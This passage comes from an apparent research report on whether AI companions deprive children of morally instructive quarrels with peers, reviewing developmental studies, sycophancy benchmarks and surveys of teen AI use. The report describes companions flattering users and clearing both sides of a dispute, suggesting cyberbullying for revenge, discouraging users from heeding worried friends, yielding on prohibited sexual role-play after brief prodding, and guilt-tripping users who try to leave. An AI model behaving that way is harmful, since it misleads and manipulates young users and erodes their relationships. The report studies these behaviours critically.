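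In a longer study, published in 2000, Lawrence Walker, Karl Hennig and Tobias Krettenauer spent four years following children who discussed moral dilemmas with their parents and friends. Li and Tomasello report that in this study, by contrast, transactive discussion was not strongly related to moral development. Children tended to advance more when the other person drew out their opinions, repeated them back and encouraged them, and Walker and his colleagues recommended "a gentle Socratic style".

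In Kruger's experiment, this kind of questioning was unrelated to the girls' later scores, but she allowed that it might work over a longer period. If both results are right, an objection may prompt a child to think again immediately, while years of someone taking an interest in her reasons do more to improve her reasoning in general. That would weaken the case for quarrels, because someone can take an interest in a child's reasons without being her equal or quarrelling with her.

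Adults can also change children's moral judgements just by telling them things. A few direct words can shift how 6- to 8-year-olds think rewards should be shared. In Rottman, Young and Kelemen's (2017) *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, 7-year-olds heard adults express disgust or anger at unfamiliar actions that seemed to harm nobody, and became more likely to call the actions wrong. Learning to condemn something apparently harmless is hardly moral progress, so evidence that children's judgements changed is not enough to show that they improved.

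### Discussions in the classroom

Classroom trials by Kohlberg and his student Moshe Blatt prompted many similar programmes. In 1985 André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma pooled 55 studies of moral education. Programmes based on discussing dilemmas raised moral judgement scores by about 0.41 standard deviations. Across all programmes, adults gained far more than junior high school pupils, whose average gain was about 0.22 standard deviations. The effect seems to be real but small at the ages most relevant to this report.

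It is less clear that one pupil has to be a full stage ahead of the other. Berkowitz, in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, calls this convention particularly controversial. An experiment he ran with Gibbs and Broughton suggested that students gained most from partners only slightly ahead of them. Kruger notes that pairs in the same experiment who had more conflict in their discussion were more likely to change. The apparent benefit of a small gap supports the first premise, since two friends of the same age often differ slightly in their reasoning but seldom by a whole stage.

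*Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. It randomly assigned 41 classes, with 704 Swiss children aged about 10, to either a discussion programme or their usual language lessons. Over a school year, the children in the programme read up to four books about groups that leave someone out, and discussed them in small groups. Their teachers were trained to let the children run the discussions, partly because earlier research had linked moral lecturing by adults to slower growth in reasoning.

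Three times during the year, all the children wrote about a new dilemma and then discussed it. In one dilemma, a boy has promised to show a newcomer around at break, but his friends badly want him for their football team. By the end of the year, the share of essays with no moral or group-related reason had fallen from 62% to 35% in the programme classes and from 60% to 50% in the others. Children in the programme also gave more moral reasons, such as the newcomer's feelings or the promise. But few weighed those reasons against loyalty to the group. Only 11% of their final essays contained both kinds of reason, compared with 9% in the other classes.

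The discussions became livelier too, but open disagreement remained rare. By the end of the year, children in the programme challenged someone's point 0.63 times per discussion on average, up from 0.10, and built on each other's points 4.4 times. Gasser and colleagues say that challenges aren't strictly necessary for progress, because children also have to compare points of view when they build on someone else's. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the year, soon after lessons on how to argue, and further practice added little.

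This is fairly strong evidence that a programme of books, lessons and guided discussion improves children's written moral reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that peer disagreement does, because the researchers tested the programme as a whole and a teacher led every discussion. The ordinary classes didn't get an equally intensive programme on something else, and nobody checked whether the gains lasted. Some children may also have guessed what kind of answer the adults wanted.

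*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* describes how children in classroom programmes of this type first learn rules for discussion, such as giving reasons and challenging ideas respectfully. This is another difference from playground arguments, in which children usually haven't agreed to any such rules.

### Quarrels that matter to the children

In *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change* (2021), Melanie Killen and Audun Dahl argue that reasoning about disagreements and dilemmas drives changes in moral judgement from childhood to adulthood. If so, children should learn from quarrels where they have something to lose. Researchers can't ethically stage many such quarrels, so the evidence comes from watching families and asking children what happened.

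Judy Dunn, a British psychologist, observed young children at home with their mothers and siblings in the 1980s. By age three, the children were most likely to give reasons in the kinds of dispute that had upset them most at 18 months. Perhaps children first learn to argue about what they most want to win. Siblings have many chances to argue, because they are roughly equals and, as *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* points out, they see directly how the other reacts to an unfair share. But Dunn's observations don't show that arguing improved the children's reasoning, which would have improved with age anyway.

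In a study published in 2005, Cecilia Wainryb and her colleagues asked children from preschool to tenth grade to describe a time when another child had hurt them and a time when they had hurt another child. When the children described being hurt, they focused on their own hurt and mostly said that the other child had been wrong. When they described hurting someone else, they shifted between what they had been trying to do and how the other child felt, and their judgments were more mixed. A child who has been on both sides has seen how differently the same kind of event looks from each. Staged dilemmas don't give her that experience, although the accounts can't show how much she learns from it.

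Parents often take part in that learning. In 2014 Holly Recchia, Wainryb and others published a study in which mothers talked with their 7-, 11- or 16-year-olds about times the child had helped or hurt someone. The mothers helped their children face the harm they had done without concluding that they were bad people. This is close to the role that Hoffman gave parents, and it suggests that a quarrel's effects may depend on a later conversation with a parent.

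It is unclear whether children learn more from quarrels with close friends than from quarrels with classmates they hardly know. Smetana and Ball found surprisingly little research on how children's relationships influence their moral evaluations. Among best friends in early adolescence, the quality of the friendship is related to how the two reason together about moral problems. This may be because a good friendship makes it easier to reason together, or because reasoning well together keeps the friendship healthy.

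### From reasoning to conduct

Children who reason better about sharing don't necessarily share more. The studies by Kruger, by Li and Tomasello, and by Gasser and colleagues all measured what children said about other people's dilemmas. Gasser's Swiss team also asked children about their relationships with classmates but left those answers out of the analysis, so even the largest trial has no results on how the children treated one another.

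The most direct evidence on conduct comes from a 1986 experiment by Jack Arbuthnot and Donald Gordon with 48 American teenagers whose teachers considered them seriously disruptive. Some of the pupils, chosen at random, met weekly in groups for several months to discuss moral dilemmas. They advanced in moral reasoning and had fewer disciplinary referrals and less contact with the police and courts than the pupils who had no groups. Some of the benefits remained a year later.

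In a 1993 study, Gibbs and his colleagues tested a programme for boys in custody in Ohio. The boys met in groups to challenge one another's excuses, practise social skills and discuss moral dilemmas. A year after release, 15% were back in custody, compared with about 40% of the boys who hadn't taken part, though these percentages are rough because the study included fewer than 60 boys. The programme had no clear effect on their scores for moral judgement. If it did change their conduct, it probably did so through something other than better moral judgement, perhaps the social skills or the other boys' refusal to accept excuses.

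Adults ran both programmes and kept the groups on task, and the participants were unusual teenagers, so neither experiment shows that ordinary quarrels improve the conduct of ordinary children. The evidence on such children is mostly correlational. Gasser and colleagues cite research in which adolescents who could manage disagreements with a close friend while staying on good terms were less susceptible to bad influences from peers. Parents also seem to matter. Girls whose parents were supportive and responsive in fifth grade were more willing in late adolescence to speak up against injustice, apparently in part because they got on better with their peers.

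In 2011, Gianluca Gini and colleagues reported that bullies at Italian schools were at least as good as other children at judging right and wrong, but showed less concern for the people they hurt. More practice at moral argument would do little to change how such bullies behave.

### When peers make things worse

Quarrels don't teach morality simply by being unpleasant. Children who are bullied are more likely to be depressed years later, and bullying lacks the conditions that Piaget thought necessary, because the victim can't refuse the bully's terms. Even a dispute between equals can go wrong. *Peer Conflict*, a brief for people who run youth programmes, warns that conflict can cause serious harm and lead to aggression when young people lack the social skills to cope with their frustration.

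Peers can also do harm when they approve of each other's bad behaviour. In the 1990s the psychologist Thomas Dishion and his colleagues filmed about 200 boys, aged 13 and 14, talking with a friend. Some pairs talked a lot about breaking rules and laughed together about it. Over the next two years those boys became more delinquent, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier behaviour. Dishion called this deviancy training. He later found that a programme meant to help high-risk teenagers by bringing them together in groups had increased their smoking and the delinquency their teachers reported. A later review by Bahr Weiss and colleagues found little evidence that group treatment generally has this effect, so the risk probably depends on the group and on how well adults run it.

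In Dishion's films, the boys' friends rewarded bad ideas with approval instead of arguing against them, much as a sycophantic chatbot might. If a teenager's closest friend applauds shoplifting, an evening apart from that friend could be morally beneficial, however the teenager spends it. A fair estimate of what young people lose by talking to AI instead of their peers has to subtract the harm that some of those peers would have done.

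### Children with less peer contact

Only children miss years of fighting over toys at home. If such fights were essential, parents and teachers would probably have noticed the results. In 1986 Toni Falbo and Denise Polit pooled 115 studies and found that only children were indistinguishable from firstborns and children from small families on the outcomes they examined. Later studies found some differences in early social skills. In one large American survey, for example, kindergarten teachers rated children with siblings as better at getting along with others. But Donna Bobbitt-Zeher and Douglas Downey found that adolescents were about as likely to name only children as friends as they were to name classmates with siblings. Only children may catch up at school, which supports the idea that children can make up for a lack of conflict in one place with conflict in another. Most of this research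 measured sociability and adjustment, though, so it provides little evidence about moral reasoning.

School closures in 2020 and 2021 separated whole classes of children at once, which reduced bullying. Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Canadian pupils in grades 4 to 12, who reported considerably less bullying during the pandemic than before. In the United States, online searches about bullying dropped by about a third when schools moved to remote lessons, and rose again as pupils returned. Time away from peers spared some children harm.

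Evidence from the pandemic also suggests that losing contact with peers may harm children's development. In a small Dutch study, Suzanne van de Groep and colleagues found that adolescents showed less concern for others and had fewer opportunities to help people in the first weeks of lockdown. In 2022, 84% of American public schools told the Department of Education that the pandemic had harmed their pupils' behavioural development. The schools' answers reflected staff impressions, and the harm may not have come from having fewer disagreements with peers. Many children also lost routines, lessons and sometimes relatives, while those with brothers and sisters at home may have quarrelled more than ever.

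## What makes an AI companion frictionless

The argument's second premise is that AI companions lack whatever makes a quarrel with a friend instructive. Its defenders often call companions frictionless, but there are several kinds of friction, and some companions cause enough of it to make their users miserable.

Zohar and colleagues argue in *Against frictionless AI* that difficulty can be useful because people learn from effort, and that AI now removes that effort from relationships as well as from work. Their inverted U separates useful from useless difficulty mostly by amount. The memory researcher Robert Bjork made a related distinction in the 1990s, when he called some obstacles to learning "desirable difficulties". Testing yourself on French verbs is harder than rereading them and works better, provided you know enough French to get some of them right. A textbook with half its pages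 missing is also harder to learn from, but the added difficulty doesn't help the student.

How useful a quarrel is to a child depends partly on what she can learn from it about the other person, not only on how difficult it is. If the 12-year-old's friend says why she is hurt, the girl has something to work on. If the friend stops speaking to her and never explains, the girl may be just as upset but learn very little.

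In the interview *Paul Bloom*, Falk quotes Bloom, one of the three authors, as saying that people benefit from others who disagree with them, who have their own things to say and "who don't listen to every story we tell". A companion might offer one of these three things without the others.

### Six kinds of friction

A friend can resist a child's wishes in at least six ways. She can disagree, refuse a request, need something herself, be unavailable, make the child live with the consequences of past behavior, or have other friends who take sides.

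Companions can disagree with users, but they don't always do so when they should. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found in its risk assessment *Social AI Companions* that companions readily supported testers who talked of dropping out of school, ignoring their parents or moving out with no plan. The assessment gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

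AI companions also refuse some requests, mainly because their developers have forbidden certain content. But Common Sense Media's testers found that some companions hesitated repeatedly over prohibited sexual role-play, then gave in after very little prodding.

Needs are harder to classify because many companions claim to have them. In the same tests, companions often said they were real, had feelings, and ate or slept. But a companion that says it is exhausted will still answer at any hour. MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* quotes the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who says AI friends are "always available" and fulfil our desires without having preferences of their own.

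AI companions are sometimes unavailable because servers fail, free accounts run out of messages or parents take phones away. A child who has to wait then learns some patience, but nothing about anyone else. But if a friend doesn't answer because his grandmother is ill, the child has to accept that his evening isn't about her.

AI companions impose very few lasting consequences for how users treat them. An app may remember an insult for months, but the user can still count on a warm reply the next day. She may lose the companion if the company discontinues it, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) calls "product sunsetting". This loss can hurt badly, but it happens to users whether or not they were kind, so it teaches them nothing about how they behaved.

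A companion also has no classmates who might hear about a quarrel and take the companion's side. But when a user quarrels with another person, the companion is a third party. Common Sense Media's testers told companions that their real friends were worried about how much they used them, and the companions discouraged the testers from listening to those friends. When a tester asked about getting revenge on someone, a companion enthusiastically suggested cyberbullying and ways to turn others against the target.

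### Measuring whose side a model takes

Researchers have studied disagreement far more than the other five kinds, because they can measure it from text alone. Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would give up a correct answer when a user insisted on a wrong one. Those tests don't work when a user describes a quarrel with a friend, because there is no correct answer to check against and she may never state the belief she wants confirmed.

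Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for such cases. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants others to accept. A socially sycophantic model protects the user's face too much, either by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might threaten it. They measure four forms of this, which the quarrel over the secret can illustrate:

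- **Validation:** the model tells the girl that her feelings make complete sense.
- **Indirectness:** it offers "some perspectives to consider" when she needs to hear that she should apologise.
- **Framing:** it accepts that the problem is her friend's silence, and never asks about the secret.
- **Moral sycophancy:** it tells her that she did nothing wrong, and would tell her friend the same.

Another AI model, GPT-4o, checks each answer for the first three. The researchers then take the rate at which each one appears in the tested model's answers and subtract the rate in people's answers to the same posts. A score of zero means that the tested model protects the user's face as often as people do.

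Moral sycophancy needs a different method, because a model that tells the girl she did nothing wrong might hold a lenient moral view of secrets. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had cleared the poster. They had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view, then asked the models to judge both versions to see whether they would clear both narrators, and so agree with whoever asked.

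The 11 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, cleared both parties in an average of 48% of conflicts. On general requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of answers (compared with 22% for people), avoided direct guidance in 84% (21% for people), and accepted the user's framing in 88% (60% for people). In one case, GPT-4o cleared a poster who had deceived a girlfriend by pretending to be broke and unemployed, saying the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

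The comparison with people probably makes the models look worse than they are. The human answers came from strangers online, who risk nothing by being blunt, and a good friend might well start with some sympathy too. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation can be appropriate. The 48% figure doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the quality of the retold posts. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If the retelling leaves out the worst thing the narrator did, a model can clear both sides without contradicting itself. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

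### Whether agreement has fallen

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports the newest scores, from tests of four models in April and May 2026. Most researchers test models through the interface that companies provide for software developers. Klem and Peters also tested them through the consumer apps, which nearly all children would use. They tested the models on 1,000 posts in which the Reddit community had blamed the poster, and on 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts.

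| Model | Validated the poster (app) | Was indirect (app) | Accepted the framing (app) | Cleared both sides (app) | Cleared both sides (developer interface) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% | 92% | 93% | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 64% | 60% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 61% | 59% | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 46% | 63% | 43% | 82% |

In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. The teenager was told they weren't in the wrong. The mother was told the same thing when she described the evening as a much-needed night out with colleagues.

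Through the developer interface, three of the four models now side with both parties in a conflict far less often than the earlier average of 48%. In the apps, the rates for those three roughly double, which erases much of the apparent improvement. Nobody ran the same test on the apps two years ago, so it is impossible to tell whether they have improved. The consumer version of ChatGPT still sided with both parties in almost half of the conflicts, and all four apps validated about nine in ten of the posters whom the community had blamed.

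The figures in the first three columns are probably too high. Klem and Peters had two people check a sample of answers, and both agreed that 30% of the answers accepted the poster's framing, whereas GPT-4o had marked 52%. The figures for clearing both sides don't rely on an AI judge, but they come from one-word verdicts, which users rarely ask for, and mostly from conflicts between adults. The models also change quickly, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while the test was running. The test didn't include companion apps such as Replika.

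### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like it. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate examples of good answers, developers usually show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. In one common method, they train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer flattery even slightly, this training makes the chatbot more flattering. Cheng and colleagues found that datasets of such preferences reward social sycophancy.

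Ratings from ordinary users can have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people complained that it flattered them absurdly. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on published copies of three small models from each stage of training. On their version of ELEPHANT, the models scored between 41% and 53% after the first stage, when they had only learned to predict text, and between 75% and 84% after learning from examples of good answers. Training on preferences then changed each score by four points or less, lowering two of the three. Across all the benchmarks, preference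 training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by about four points on average.

If this holds for larger models, developers would have to change the example answers as well as find stricter raters to remove sycophancy. But Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote many of the examples, and those models had already been through preference training. A small model could therefore learn raters' preferences from those answers before anyone trained it on ratings.

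Neither explanation accounts for the gap between the apps and the developer interface. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their consumer apps to be warm, but they couldn't test this in their study. It would fit with Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warmer makes them more sycophantic. Makers of companion apps also have an incentive to keep users talking. Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement. With such a product, the time users spend talking to it serves as feedback, so they don't have to rate anything.

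### Companions that plead, sulk or refuse

Agreement is only part of what people mean by "frictionless", and several common experiences with companions don't fit the word at all.

Some companions make it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six platforms. The researchers had GPT play the user for a few exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including telling the user it is too soon to go, implying that leaving will hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye. Because the user was simulated, these replies don't show how a lonely 14-year-old would respond.

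Users describe feeling this pressure. Knox and colleagues cite research on Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion when they deleted it or left it idle. They also reproduce a Reddit post by a user who had realised that the companion would be alone if they ever stopped writing. "I want to be sure she's ok," the post said. This user was plainly thinking hard about another's feelings, which is what friction is supposed to encourage.

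The 12-year-old feels uncomfortable both when she has hurt her friend and when a companion begs her not to log off. To settle things with her friend, she has to deal with what she did, not just spend more time with her. She can end the companion's pleading just by staying, even though she has done nothing wrong. This friction serves the company, which gains a longer session. If it teaches her anything about obligation, it may be that decent people give in to whoever sounds most upset.

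A possessive friend can also make a child feel guilty for going home, but the friend will eventually get hungry or fall asleep, and other children may tell her to stop.

Role-play characters can be jealous or cruel because someone wrote them that way. A teenager who chats with a school bully character may be insulted all evening, so the conversation has friction. But she chose the character, much as she might choose a horror film, and it objects to things in the story, not to anything she did at school that day. Jealousy can also affect her life outside the story. Knox and colleagues' examples of harm include a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people. That companion creates friction by resisting the user's wishes, but by keeping her away from her friends it also removes the friction she would have with them.

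Safety refusals are a better challenge to the claim that companions are frictionless. Suppose the girl asks for help writing a message to humiliate her friend, and the companion declines. This is real resistance, and she can't wear it down by sulking. In Piaget's terms, though, the refusal is closer to a teacher's rule than to a friend's objection, because the company decided it in advance and the girl had no say in it. If the companion only cites its guidelines, she learns where the limit is, whereas telling her that her friend would be mortified in front of the whole class is roughly what Hoffman wanted parents to do. What she learns therefore depends a good deal on the wording of the refusal, which is easy to change.

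Users can often get around all of this friction. Many chatbots let them ask for a different reply or edit what they wrote, and some let them delete part of the conversation and continue from there. If the companion tells the girl that the secret wasn't hers to tell, she can try again, perhaps leaving out the detail that made her look bad. Klem and Peters inadvertently measured how well this might work by giving each post to each app three times, in fresh conversations. The marking for indirectness differed between attempts in about a third of cases, and the marking for framing in about a quarter, though some of this variation may come from the AI judge. The verdicts on who was in the wrong were steadier, with the result for a pair changing in only about 9% of cases.

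A child can also ask one friend after another until someone agrees with her, but that takes effort, the friends may talk to each other about it, and she can't make the first one forget the question. AI companions offer a good deal of friction that users can undo, so it is more accurate to call that friction optional than to call the companions frictionless.

### Harmful traits that add friction

In a conceptual paper, Knox and colleagues examined four potentially harmful traits of AI companions in detail. They drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and proposed causes and effects for each. They say they did not test these causal links. They count something as a harm only if people end up worse off than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one.

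Davidson (2026), in *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a summary from the University of Texas, introduces the work with a warning about relationships that "never challenge us". Most of the four traits concern something else:

- The relationship has no natural end, because a companion doesn't move away, drift apart from its user or die.
- The company can withdraw the product.
- The companion shows high attachment anxiety, for example by saying that it fears abandonment.
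- It makes users feel protective towards it.

Only the lack of an ending is clearly an absence of friction, and even that becomes a burden for users who feel they can never stop. Anxiety and protectiveness place demands on the user. So a companion could be bad for a child by demanding too much of her as well as too little, and a developer who adds friction without specifying which kind could easily make things worse.

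Knox and colleagues also suggest why pleasing users can fail to help them. They distinguish what people want now from what they want to want. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, but giving them one satisfies only the immediate desire. In the same way, the girl wants to hear that she did nothing wrong, but she may also want to be someone her friend can trust. The best ending to a companion relationship that they describe comes from the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left if their owners raised them well.

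### A simulated month with a companion

Tests of single replies may miss harms that build up over weeks. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, tried to capture these harms by running six AI models as companions for 30 simulated days at a time. Software played every user, so no children took part. The simulated users ranged from preschoolers to people in their twenties, with low, moderate or high psychological vulnerability, and the software updated each one's state of mind daily. The 432 trials covered 12,960 simulated days, each scored for safety from 0 to 4.

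The models scored lowest on cognitive trust, averaging about 2.6. This category includes whether a companion encourages users to rely too heavily on its authority. Their second-lowest score was on emotional dependence, at about 2.8. They averaged a little over 3.1 in the areas closest to moral development, such as social skills and values. The models scored lowest with simulated users in their twenties and those aged 3 to 6. They did better with those aged 7 to 13 and 14 to 18, averaging about 3.2 for each group.

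Shen and colleagues' main claim is that short tests overestimate safety. They counted the trials whose running average was still at least as good as the first day's score. By day 30, between 38% and 56% of trials met that standard, depending on the model. But every trial meets it on the first day by definition, and if scores varied randomly without getting worse, about half would be expected to fall below it by the end, which is close to what the study found. The results for simulated adolescents are somewhat harder to explain this way, because the share of their trials meeting the standard kept falling late in the month, when random variation should mostly have averaged out.

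Even a clear decline would have applied only to how the models treated simulated users. Shen and colleagues' software can make a simulated eight-year-old more dependent on a companion, but only in the way its designers expect, and a real child might lose interest by the second week.

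## How young people use AI companions

The third premise is that enough young people take personal troubles to AI companions. Estimates for American teenagers range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, mainly because researchers asked about different things. Trying a companion once out of curiosity matters little for moral development, and a teenager who uses one every week may only be playing. The premise depends on how many young people confide in a companion when they could have talked to a person.

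### Nearly three in four

The highest estimate comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report in which 72% of the American teenagers surveyed said they had used an AI companion at least once. The survey covered 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, before Character.AI announced its ban on under-18s. About half (52%) used AI companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them every day.

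The teenagers first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples but also covered ChatGPT and Claude when people use them as companions. Its examples of companion use included chatting about your day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. Under this definition, a teenager who once had ChatGPT talk like a character from a favourite show and one who tells Replika everything both count as companion users.

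Robb and Mann asked teenage users how they used or viewed AI companions, and let them choose more than one answer. 46% chose "a tool or program". A third used companions for social interaction, including 18% who practised conversation, 12% who wanted emotional or mental health support and 12% who role-played. 9% treated a companion as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romance or flirting. The most common reasons users gave were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), while 12% said they could tell a companion things they wouldn't tell friends or family.

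*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media's press release for its survey, quotes the organisation's chief executive describing a generation that is "replacing human connection with machines". The organisation was campaigning for a ban on companions for minors, and its own data do little to support his claim. Among teenagers who used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent more time with companions. Time is an imperfect measure, though, because a teenager who spends more time with friends may still take serious problems to a chatbot.

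The survey also produced the widely repeated finding that 31% of teenagers find talking to companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Robb and Mann asked all respondents this question, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so it is unclear what some respondents were comparing.

### One in eight

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% said they used chatbots, mostly to look things up, do schoolwork or have fun. Only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

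Robb and Mann's survey for Common Sense Media also found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, so the two surveys got the same result on roughly the same question. Most of the gap between one in eight and three in four therefore arises because the lower figure covers teenagers who sought support from an AI system, while the higher one covers those who had ever tried a companion, broadly defined.

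### "They or a friend"

Two other figures are easy to misread because they include the experiences of students' friends. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 American high school students for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. In the survey, 42% said that AI had served as a friend or companion to them "or a friend of theirs", and 19% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with it. Michigan Public's headline, *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), continues "or knows someone who has", but a reader could easily miss that.

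When a survey asks students whether they or their friends do something, many more can say yes than do it themselves. Suppose each student answers for herself and four close friends, and 10% of all students use AI as a friend or companion. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, almost exactly what the survey found. Similarly, if 4% of students had romantic relationships with AI, about 18% would say yes. The true rates could be higher than 10% and 4%, because students may not know what their friends do in private and because friends tend to have similar habits. They could be lower if students have more than four friends in mind or repeat rumours.

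In the same survey, 43% of students said that they or a friend had sought advice from AI on relationships with friends, family or romantic partners. This question is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring whether young people consult chatbots about their quarrels. Under the same assumptions, the result would mean that roughly one student in ten had sought such advice themselves during the school year.

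### Confiding in a chatbot

Robb and Mann asked users whether they had ever chosen to talk to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious. A third had, but half of those had done it only once or twice, and 4% of users did it frequently. Of all the teenagers surveyed, about 24% had ever done it, 11% had done it more than once or twice, and 3% did it frequently.

A newer survey suggests that confiding in AI is more common than Pew found. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children. AI use may have grown in the six months since Pew's survey, but the difference in wording probably explains more of the gap. A girl who mentions that she is nervous while asking for help with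 revision has discussed her feelings, but she might not say that she got emotional support. Only 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all the children, discussed feelings or problems with it at least once a week.

Common Sense Media also asked whom the children would turn to first with their feelings or personal problems. Most (56%) chose an adult, 32% chose a friend, and 5% chose an AI chatbot.

The table puts these results in order. The figures marked "about" convert shares of users into shares of everyone surveyed.

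| Survey | Ages | What young people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Had ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Laird and colleagues | High school | They or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion | 42% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Had ever discussed feelings or problems with AI | About 32% |
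| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Had chosen a companion over a person for a serious talk more than once or twice | About 11% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussed feelings or problems with AI at least weekly | About 11% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Would take feelings or problems to a chatbot first | 5% |

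About one in ten young Americans seem to confide in AI repeatedly, and one in twenty or fewer seem to prefer confiding in AI to confiding in a person. One in ten would be about two million teenagers in the United States, so the third premise seems true of a large minority but not of the typical teenager.

More of the children would take a problem first to an adult than to a friend, which also complicates the argument. A child who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may often be doing so instead of telling their mother. Hoffman's account gives parents the leading role, so missing that conversation could matter as much as missing the quarrel itself.

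### Children under 13

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but many younger children use them anyway. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 young people. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds. By age 13 the share was nearly three-quarters, according to Chatterjee's NPR report *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

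In the March survey, chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds was higher, at 58%. Children are unlikely to have given up chatbots over the summer, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the question was asked. Both figures are far above the 20% that Children and Screens cites for preteens.

Younger children confide in AI less than older ones. In the March survey, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 or 17. Still, a little under a quarter of all 9- to 12-year-olds had done so at least once, so the 12-year-old who tells a companion about her friend's silence is fairly ordinary. Younger users may also trust AI more. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted companions' information or advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

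If Piaget was right that peers matter most between about 7 and 12, children of that age are more important to the argument than teenagers. But the surveys start at age 9, so they leave out 7- and 8-year-olds, as well as the preschoolers Grindal is most worried about.

These surveys also provide little information about AI toys. The March survey gave children examples of AI, including chatbots, search summaries, image generators, learning tools and writing assistants, but no toys. Robb and Mann's survey included no one under 13. The two children who put Gremmy to bed would have been too young for either survey. Sales figures wouldn't show how much children use the toys, because some children talk to a new toy all day and others forget about it within a week. Researchers would need to ask parents how often their child talks to the toy and whether the child does so alone.

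### Outside the United States

The broadest international figure comes from a survey of more than 16,000 young people by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), quoting the news site 404 Media, reports that 33% said they had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

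Only about 7% of the sample lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of them had a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so at least four in five users also had a close friend. In theory, these users have someone to quarrel with, but the figures don't show whether they take their quarrels to the friend or the companion.

Use of AI companions may vary a lot between places. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* found that about three-quarters of the pupils surveyed had used generative AI at least once, mostly for schoolwork, but few used it socially. The data couldn't show whether the reason was limited access to companion platforms, local culture or lack of interest.

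### Who confides in AI

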